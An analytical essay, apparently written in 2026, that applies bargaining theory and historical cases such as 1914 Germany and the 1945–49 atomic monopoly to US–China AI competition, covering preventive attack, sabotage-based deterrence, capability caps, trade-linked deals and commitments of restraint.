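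Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq in much the same way. Saddam Hussein had no active nuclear programme, but the Bush administration believed he did. In a quotation included in the discussion of the *Political Violence at a Glance* article, the political scientist David Lake objected that nearly everyone, including the whole administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons, so there was little uncertainty to explain the war. The objection is serious if uncertainty means doubt in the attacker's mind, but the theory can still explain the war if what mattered was that Iraq could not prove it had no programme.

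Visibility also fails to prevent a shift if stopping it would be too damaging. If an attack meant losses of 0.4 in the example, more than the 0.3 at stake, the government could build openly. The article predicted that the United States would be well placed to deter China from building a navy able to operate worldwide, because the project would be large enough to see easily and would take decades to bring benefits. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships. The buildup was visible, but Washington had no way to stop it that was worth the risk.

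### A factory and a training run

China's industrial growth fits Krainin's model better. It is slow, it has lasted for decades, and other governments can follow it through trade figures and satellite images. It rarely changes the balance of power dramatically in a single year. The danger is that Washington might look ten or twenty years ahead and decide that the total shift is unacceptable.

AI is closer to the case that Debs and Monteiro describe, because it can change quickly and outsiders see only part of it. Large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, but new training methods and unreleased models are much easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that no one can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that even direct tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

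A government could see every computer its rival owned and still suspect a hidden military programme. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that civilian and military uses of AI are almost impossible to tell apart. Inspections detailed enough to distinguish them would expose military and commercial secrets.

Two features of AI fit this model less well. First, most US investment comes from private companies seeking profit, so a Chinese threat against Washington might not stop it. Second, the delay between investment and results could be very short. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to become superhuman, but a large, unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch it off guard. China would then learn of the breakthrough too late to deter or prevent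 it.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's theory supports Kreps's case for transparency more than her case for speed. A faster race shortens the period of uncertainty, but it also leaves less time to find out what a rival is doing before deciding whether to attack.

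### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument that a state might attack a rival's AI programme comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to be so powerful that no great power would let another control it alone. Rivals would want to stop the leading country's project before it succeeded, because that country could dominate them if it kept control of the technology and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

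They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could respond to a rival's bid for dominance by covertly sabotaging a model's training or physically attacking data centres. Because each side would expect this response, neither would make the bid. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM works only if states can see each other's AI projects and would lose little by attacking them.

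In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts both conditions. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A country might also reach superintelligence before its rival could act, then use it to block the attack. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side could benefit from striking first because the other could still retaliate. MAIM instead relies on constant readiness to strike first.

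Those objections are strongest against large military strikes. A single hacker or employee with the right access might be able to spoil one training run. But a small, deniable operation is less likely to stop a whole national programme, and the attacker would have to repeat it as the target repaired the damage. A government may therefore find sabotage easy enough to try, even if it isn't effective enough to deter a rival.

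American analysts have begun to discuss preventive attacks openly. In an August 2026 study, CNAS recommended that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study, wanted the options to include strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes was worried about a surprise Chinese breakthrough, and his worry shows that a country ahead in AI can still fear losing its lead. William Hartung, an American arms analyst quoted by the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over what China might do with them.

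Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But that war had already begun, so the attacks are only weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to slow a rival's AI.

### Beliefs, resilience and restraint

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the facts. If he is right, a government could attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, or do nothing because it wrongly thought the advantage was years away.

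People who advise governments face an awkward choice, because warning leaders about what AI could do might help them prepare for it but also make them more willing to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when AI development might tempt states to go to war. In the newsletter Import AI's summary, an AI race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential, but admits that the US government has less influence over these beliefs than companies looking for investment do.

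Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack:

- A state can make its AI programme harder to damage by hiding, defending or duplicating important facilities. Most of the cost comes up front, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.
- It can threaten retaliation. This works best against a large missile strike, because everyone would know who launched it. It works less well against sabotage that the attacker expects to keep secret.
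- It can make peace more attractive through transparency, shared technology or other rewards. These have to continue over time and depend on good behaviour, since either side could withdraw them.

The three can interfere with one another. A government that hides and protects its data centres becomes harder to attack but also harder to trust. MAIM takes the opposite approach, and some of its supporters propose leaving AI facilities exposed so that rivals feel able to stop them. Mueller notes that it would be difficult to make the large and varied American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone.

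Mazarr prefers resilience combined with restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies for disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter an adversary's new military capabilities. They intend their strategy to help avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

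Mazarr's proposal depends on progress being gradual. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields much earlier than others, so he sees no single moment when one country could dominate the other. If he is right, resilience gives a country time to adapt. But if one breakthrough could decide the contest, protecting its own data centres would do little to reassure a country about what its rival was building.

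China also might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies develop AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would slow research that China hoped to benefit from, and espionage would be much more useful. Mazarr finds that neither government currently seems to expect sudden defeat. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

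### Germany and Russia before 1914

History offers some evidence about what governments do when their sources of power move in different directions. *Past Eras of Great Power Competition* (Lynch and Hoffman, 2020) cites the political scientist Graham Allison's finding that 12 of 16 contests between a rising power and an established one ended in war. Counts like this depend on which state is classified as rising. They treat Imperial Germany as a rising challenger to Britain, but in 1914 German generals thought their country was declining relative to Russia.

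Germany was ahead of Russia on most measures of current strength. It probably had the best army in Europe and made more than three times as much steel. But Russia had well over twice as many people, its industry was growing fast, and a new military programme would have enlarged its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917. Russia was also using French loans to build railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened to make the plan useless.

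Germans who wanted their country's power to grow drew different conclusions about timing because they looked at different parts of that power. Hugo Stinnes, a leading industrialist, reportedly said in 1911 that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the army, wanted war "the sooner the better", but Admiral Tirpitz asked for another 18 months because the navy was not ready.

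Russia had the most reason to delay in July 1914, because by 1917 it would have been in a much stronger position to resist. It had backed down before, in the 1909 crisis over Bosnia. But Russian ministers argued that their earlier concessions had only encouraged Germany, and Russia mobilised to support Serbia. This decision is hard to explain with a theory in which rising states concede now to win more later.

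In *Better Now Than Later* (2014), the political scientist Jack Snyder points out that all the continental great powers thought 1914 a better time to fight than later. This seems paradoxical because a shift in relative military power cannot be bad for everyone, but it can happen if each government focuses on a different danger. German generals, for example, feared Russia's growing army, while French leaders worried that voters would stop supporting three years of compulsory military service.

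Historians still disagree about how much these fears mattered. Fritz Fischer argued from the 1960s that German leaders deliberately risked a major war to gain dominance in Europe, and treated the 1912 meeting as important evidence of this. Others think the meeting had little practical result. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely, describing a chain of decisions in several capitals. Copeland gives fear of decline the largest role. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, which is easier to reconcile with their hope that Russia would stay out.

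The 1914 case fits Krainin's model better than Debs and Monteiro's. Russia's military programme was public, since its parliament voted on the funding, yet the danger of a German attack did not stop it. Germany also waited some years after its generals first became alarmed, which resembles a delayed war. However, Moltke and other commanders could still believe in a quick victory, a hope that nuclear weapons would have made absurd.

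The United States today resembles imperial Germany in having the stronger military while a rival with a larger population gains potential power. But Germany was also well ahead of Russia in industry, whereas China leads the United States. A German victory in 1914 could have destroyed the Russian army before its expansion was complete. American bombs could not remove China's engineers or its manufacturing experience, so a preventive attack would gain much less time relative to the losses it would bring.

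### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States ended the Second World War with the only atomic bombs and an economy roughly three to four times as large as the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people and much of its industry, but it kept the largest army in Europe and was rebuilding quickly. It was also working on its own bomb, so American officials expected to lose their monopoly eventually.

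American experts disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had helped lead wartime research, expected a rival to need only about three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as 20. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design closely copied from an American one obtained through espionage.

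Debs and Monteiro think this kind of uncertainty can cause preventive war. Groves argued in early 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, wanted the West to press for a settlement while it alone had the bomb, because he thought this would make a lasting peace without bloodshed more likely. His argument is almost exactly the declining state's reason for wanting an early deal.

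The United States proposed an early deal, the Baruch Plan, in June 1946. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asked to give up its advantage before it could be sure the other would keep its promise, and the talks failed. Delay suited Stalin, whose scientists needed more time.

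The United States never launched a preventive war, and historians give several reasons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* emphasises ethical, political and normative restraints. There were also practical obstacles. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40 per cent but would not by themselves force a surrender. Meanwhile, Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe.

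Not all American leaders believed that time was against them. The United States was building more bombs, so its ability to strike was improving in the short run even as the end of its nuclear monopoly approached. The diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that patient containment could eventually lead to the break-up or gradual mellowing of Soviet power. A government that expects to lose one advantage may still be willing to wait if it thinks its overall position will improve.

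Marc Trachtenberg's *A Wasting Asset* (1988) found that American officials took preventive war more seriously than many historians had assumed, especially as the Soviet arsenal began to grow after 1949. President Truman publicly rejected the idea in 1950. It is hard to tell how much moral objections mattered, because the war would also have been difficult to win. A larger American arsenal might have been a harder test of those objections.

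The American atomic monopoly also brought less bargaining power than its size suggested. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that American atomic weapons made Stalin more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, because he did not want to seem intimidated. An American lead in AI could similarly deter Beijing from some risks while making it more stubborn in negotiations.

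As in the late 1940s, the United States leads in a new technology, its rival is gaining industrial strength, and nobody knows how long the lead will last. But the United States then had by far the larger industrial economy and a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, while Chinese AI laboratories are only months behind today. Most importantly, China can retaliate against American cities with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1948. If Washington thought a preventive war was too dangerous when it alone had the bomb, it has far more reason to think so now. Sabotage and economic restrictions carry less risk, so they are the more likely responses if both governments come to fear waiting.

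## Agreements that could survive opposed trends

An agreement between rivals lasts only as long as each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The terms must therefore stay attractive to both governments while AI shifts the balance of power toward the United States and industry shifts it toward China.

### A limit on AI alone

In the main example, the American share of AI rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the American share of industry falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If w, the weight on AI, is one half, American bargaining power is still 0.6 at the later date. If the two governments freeze the AI share at 0.6 and leave industry alone, American bargaining power falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, because the freeze stops the trend that favours the United States but not the one that favours China.

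Beijing gains 0.1 by this arithmetic but may object anyway, because the freeze keeps China behind in AI permanently. Chinese leaders may also expect to catch up. If China drew level in AI without an agreement, American bargaining power would fall to 0.45, so the freeze would leave China 0.05 worse off. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (2026) predicted before the September summit that neither government would sign a rule that locked in the other's advantage. The Soviet Union's experience adds to Chinese suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls that when he told a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

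Capping the capability of models would not freeze shares, because the leader would stop at the cap while the follower caught up, which might take China only months. The table shows American bargaining power at the later date.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| AI shares frozen at today's level | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Capability cap, and China catches up | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

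The more Washington believes in AI, the more either limit seems to cost.

### When both sides fear the technology

These objections leave out the danger of AI itself. Suppose unlimited development has a probability q of causing a disaster that destroys the whole disputed good, and a freeze removes this risk. If w is one half, Washington compares 0.6 × (1 − q) with 0.5 and prefers the freeze if q is above about 17 per cent. If Beijing expects to catch up, it compares 0.55 × (1 − q) with 0.5 and prefers the freeze if q is above about 9 per cent.

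The thresholds fall sharply if a disaster would destroy more than the good in dispute. If each country would also lose something worth ten times as much as that good, such as its own survival, Washington should accept the freeze at a risk of about 1 per cent and Beijing at about 0.5 per cent. A small shared risk can therefore outweigh both countries' objections, provided that the freeze removes the risk and each side trusts the other to comply.

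*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about superintelligence. It describes the choice to race as a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give it enough confidence. But if mutual restraint were worth only 2.5, the chance would have to be above two in three.

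A government can also recognise the danger of superintelligence and still race to build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington holds back. Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower Washington's estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

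Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. The second reason looks weak now that the leading laboratories sell their frontier models to businesses. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to detect.

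### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI proposed a cap on AI capability that would rise over time. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

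A rising limit is easier for both governments to accept than a permanent one because it does not lock in their ranking, but it could still erase the American lead. If the limit rose once a year, a Chinese laboratory six months behind would reach it six months before the next increase, and the two countries would start the next step even. American laboratories would stay ahead only if they were also first to prove their safeguards.

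Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to the measure in December, replying that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Above all, OpenAI was addressing laboratories rather than governments. If only American companies accepted the limits, Chinese companies would have time to catch up.

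### Paying for AI limits with trade

China could compensate the United States for an AI freeze with trade concessions. In the earlier two-dispute example, a package deal worked because each government conceded the issue it cared about less. For this deal, the two governments would first have to agree on how much the freeze is worth.

The freeze moves 0.2 × w of bargaining power from the United States to China. If both governments are optimistic, with Washington putting w at 0.8 and Beijing at 0.2, Washington wants at least 0.16 in return and Beijing will give no more than 0.04. If both are pessimistic, with Washington putting w at 0.2 and Beijing at 0.8, Washington would accept 0.04 and Beijing would give up to 0.16. Pessimism therefore makes it easier to agree on terms for this kind of package, although it also makes each side more worried that the other will break the agreement.

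Real concessions are harder to value than these numbers make them look. The United States put several conditions on licences to sell China a single product, Nvidia's H200 chip, and Beijing then turned the chip down. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales. An American laboratory had to check every shipment, buyers had to rule out military use, and 25 per cent of the revenue was to go through the United States.

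Timing is also a problem, because China could keep any chips it had already received, while the United States would have to trust it to honour safety commitments for years. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. He prefers narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, in which the two sides would compare methods without revealing sensitive data. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) also favours a modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Both proposals are easier to agree on because neither requires a government to give up a growing advantage, but they would do little to change the trends.

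A package also gives domestic opponents more chances to stop it. If an AI deal and a trade deal each had an independent 70 per cent chance of surviving domestic politics, a package that needed both would have a 49 per cent chance. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But linkage can also win support at home. It helped at the Bonn summit of 1978 because some officials in each capital already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding.

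For now, the two governments are negotiating over trade and AI separately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September he was exploring "a bigger deal", but according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he meant a broader economic agreement. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, did not expect a grand bargain in 2026. They argued that Beijing had little reason to risk major concessions without knowing what China policy would follow Trump's.

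### Terms that adjust to later evidence

Governments that disagree about the future can agree to terms that depend on what happens. When both were optimistic in the earlier example, Washington wanted at least 0.67 of the disputed good and Beijing at least 0.47, so no fixed division could satisfy both.

Suppose the two governments choose a measurable sign that AI is transforming industry, such as a 25 per cent rise in American factory output per worker by 2030. The United States gets 0.75 of the good if the rise happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. Washington thinks the rise is 80 per cent likely, while Beijing thinks it is 20 per cent likely.

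- Washington expects 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.69.
- Beijing expects 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.49.

Both governments would rather sign than wait, because they are in effect betting against each other and each expects to win. Such a deal is also fairly likely to last if the indicator that settles the bet tracks real bargaining power, because the losing government would then be in a weaker position to demand new terms.

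A deal that gives more to whichever side gains power suits pessimists much less well than optimists. If Washington thought the rise only 20 per cent likely and Beijing thought it 80 per cent likely, they would expect shares of 0.51 and 0.31 respectively, and both would prefer a fixed division of 0.60 and 0.40. They would most like insurance that gave a larger share to whichever side had lost ground, but the side that had gained would then have both the power and the motive to break the deal.

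Adjustable terms need a measure that both sides trust and neither can easily manipulate. Laboratories can train models to do well on a benchmark, or hide what their models can do. Economic statistics are no more trustworthy, since outside estimates of China's growth in 2024 were about half the official figure. A broad measure that independent observers can check, such as electricity generation, is harder to fake but indicates less about AI's importance.

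Governments have used adjustable terms in arms control before. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a signatory exceed its limits if its security was threatened by an outside country's new warship construction, which other navies could count.

### Bargaining over power itself

The usual theory lets states bargain over the disputed good but treats their future power as fixed. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not give up some of the strength that frightens its rival. In his basic model, two states negotiate over both territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. He proves that they never fight, however large or fast the coming shift in power.

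The earlier two-period example shows why. The declining state expected 1.5 from war and at most 1.2 from peace, because its chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose the rising state gives up enough weapons to keep that chance just above 0.6. The declining state can then expect slightly more than 0.5 in the second period. If it also gets all of the first period's good, peace is worth slightly more than 1.5 to it, so it prefers peace to war. The rising state keeps almost 0.5 in the second period, compared with 0.3 from fighting. It no longer has to promise to be generous later, because it has given up the weapons it would need to demand more.

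Chadefaux's main historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, but it gave up part of that future lead by accepting equal limits and agreeing to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The treaty system lasted until Japan left it in the mid-1930s. In the meantime, navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit. Laboratories could similarly respond to a narrow AI limit by competing in areas it does not cover.

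With opposed trends, each country has a growing source of power that it could restrain. If the American shares of AI and industry both stayed at 0.6, American bargaining power would be 0.6 whatever the value of w, so the two governments would no longer need to agree about how much AI matters. Partial restraint could also be enough for them to settle. If the AI share rose only to 0.65 and the industrial share fell only to 0.55, the optimists' disagreement over w would amount to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, less than the 0.10 they would lose through delay.

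Economic growth and AI are hard to limit by agreement because both are valuable for more than the power they bring. Cannons have little other use, but growth makes people richer, and Chadefaux uses China as his example of a state that might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure others. Limiting frontier AI would similarly deprive the United States of profits and perhaps medical advances.

Chadefaux finds that war can return if two states value the future differently and the same thing provides both benefits and power. An impatient rising state won't give up enough today to satisfy a patient rival that fears decline. He suggests that democracies may be less patient than autocracies, which would make a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. The United States and China fit that description in AI. But Chadefaux warns that a government's patience is hard to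 observe.

His result has other limits:

- Some sources of power come in large steps. A country either has its first nuclear weapon or doesn't, so it may be impossible to give up just enough. A breakthrough to superintelligence could be similar.
- Other countries are watching. If China cut its forces to reassure Washington, it would also be weaker against India and Japan.
- Leaders may pay for concessions at home. A gunman shot the Japanese prime minister Osachi Hamaguchi in 1930, after he had accepted naval limits that nationalists considered a betrayal. A later government may also abandon the schedule.

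A state cannot hand over its experience, but it may still be able to offset a gain in knowledge by giving up material resources, because, as Chadefaux points out, the two usually work in combination. If AI power depended equally on algorithms and chips, growing with the square root of their product, a country that doubled the quality of its algorithms could offset the gain by halving its chips. Chips also suit a treaty better than models do, because a laboratory can restore a deleted model from a copy in minutes, while a destroyed chip takes much longer to replace.

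Chadefaux also discusses a way to restrain power without stopping growth. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, put French and German production under a common authority that could monitor firms and impose fines. Germany could grow richer, but its neighbours would get early warning if it started preparing for war. A jointly monitored computing centre might do something similar for AI. But France and West Germany both depended on American protection, and no outside power could protect the United States and China in the same way.

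### Short truces

A short truce lets both governments avoid deciding what the future balance will be. If one side gains 0.04 of bargaining power a year and would lose 0.03 from a breakdown, it will tolerate the old terms for about nine months. After that, its rival has to offer something better. A truce that expires sooner lets the two sides adjust the terms before either wants to break them.

This works only if the two sides actually adjust their agreements. In the present trade truce, they have mostly renewed the existing arrangement. According to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), the two-month extension postponed the central questions, including tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions, to the next round. Meanwhile, businesses have to invest without knowing what the rules will be. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce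 by 2 months* (2026) reported that China carried out its part of the extension by announcing that it would keep certain trade measures suspended. China could reinstate those measures just as simply.

A truce does not prevent new measures in areas it leaves out. After the Shenzhen meeting, analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American curbs on AI chips to test the détente.

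Short truces would work badly for AI development. During a two-month pause in training, laboratories could keep buying chips and preparing experiments, then make up much of the lost time afterward. A truce of any length would also fail to reassure a government worried about its position in ten years, because the underlying shift in power would continue.

### A promise from the leader in AI

The United States could make one kind of commitment without any concession from China. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how Washington might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The promise is meant to prevent a desperate attack, and it is narrow enough that the United States could still use its lead to get better terms on trade or chips.

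Spending money to show good faith would not work well, because an aggressive government would pay more than a peaceful one. Both would pay to avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive one also wants the chance to dominate later. Public promises put a leader's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant country would have less need for a good reputation abroad.

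A more promising option is for Washington to deposit valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its word. The paper suggests keeping a large number of AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked.

The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and AI could make those gains enormous. A deposit worth 5 per cent of annual American output would be worth only 0.5 per cent of that output if it grew tenfold. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so Washington would have to keep adding to the deposit. An aggressive government might try to recover it by force, though it would then have to attack the host and its rival at the same time.

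Washington could go further and build AI systems that could not help with such an attack or would refuse to. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably. Beijing would also need to know that the systems it could inspect were safe and that no secret ones existed. Smaller steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. None of these steps would be convincing alone, but several together might reassure a government that was already unsure whether the threat was real.

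Opposed trends make the task easier in one respect. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that the promise may need to last only until rivals catch up in AI or gain an advantage elsewhere. If Beijing expects its industrial strength to offset an American lead within a decade, it needs reassurance only for that decade. The third party could return the deposit to Washington an agreed time after American AI had reached a certain level, giving both sides time to negotiate a new balance.

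### Chips and minerals as a guarantee

No court can enforce these agreements, but each country can punish the other by cutting off supplies it needs. China depends on American chips and the United States on Chinese minerals, and this mutual vulnerability already supports the trade truce.

A threat of this kind enforces a promise as long as the loss from punishment exceeds the gain from cheating. If Washington would gain 0.08 by breaking a deal but lose 0.15 if China stopped exporting rare earths, it keeps the deal. If new mines and factories reduce that loss to 0.05, the threat no longer gives it a reason to comply. China can anticipate this, so it may press for concessions while its threat still works.

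Each government is working to escape its dependence on the other. In late 2025 Bessent promised to reduce American reliance on Chinese rare earths within 18–24 months, or by some time in 2027. Kelly and Hirson describe Chinese leaders as increasingly confident that they can break America's hold on advanced chips over the next several years. Enodo Economics cites reports from July 2026 that a state-backed firm in Shanghai had begun making China's first domestic immersion lithography machines, which can produce many chips below the most advanced level. The machines have not yet been proven in large-scale production.

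Bessent's timetable is probably optimistic, given China's long head start. But if he is right, China could lose its main way to punish the United States while still needing foreign chips, and Washington would have less reason to keep its promises.

The two threats also work at different speeds. Chinese restrictions shut down important production lines in the United States and Europe in 2025. Cutting off chips works more slowly because China can keep using the chips it already owns. Renting computing to China would give Washington a faster threat, since a provider can cut off access immediately. For the same reason, Beijing would be unwise to rely on rented computing for anything essential.

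Carrying out either threat also weakens it by giving the other side more reason to find new suppliers, as each round of restrictions did in 2025. Mutual dependence is therefore a reasonable guarantee for agreements lasting a year or two, but a poor one for a promise about the balance of power in the 2030s.

### What happens when talks start late

We have little direct evidence about how governments would negotiate close to a breakthrough in AI, but simulation games offer some hints. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies as they develop increasingly powerful AI.

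Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, when one side was close to transformative AI. These talks usually failed because the players ran out of time to find terms that suited both governments. When they reached a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and players often cheated in those games too.

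The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then agreed on strict verification. The organisers also thought that a good outcome often required a guarantee that both political systems would survive, which supports the case for a promise of restraint. American elections were a recurring problem. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the change usually disrupted existing agreements badly, though this partly reflects how players imagined a Republican president would behave.

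The findings are three organisers' recollections, not a controlled experiment, and the rules of the game encouraged rivalry. But they fit the theory of bargaining under optimism, in which two sides may settle well before a burst of new evidence but hold out once it is close. They also suggest that modest arrangements such as the AI incident channel and the Board of Trade have some value. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit mattered, despite the lack of a diplomatic breakthrough, because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Officials who had worked together for years could also start negotiating sooner if a breakthrough left them only weeks to reach a deal.
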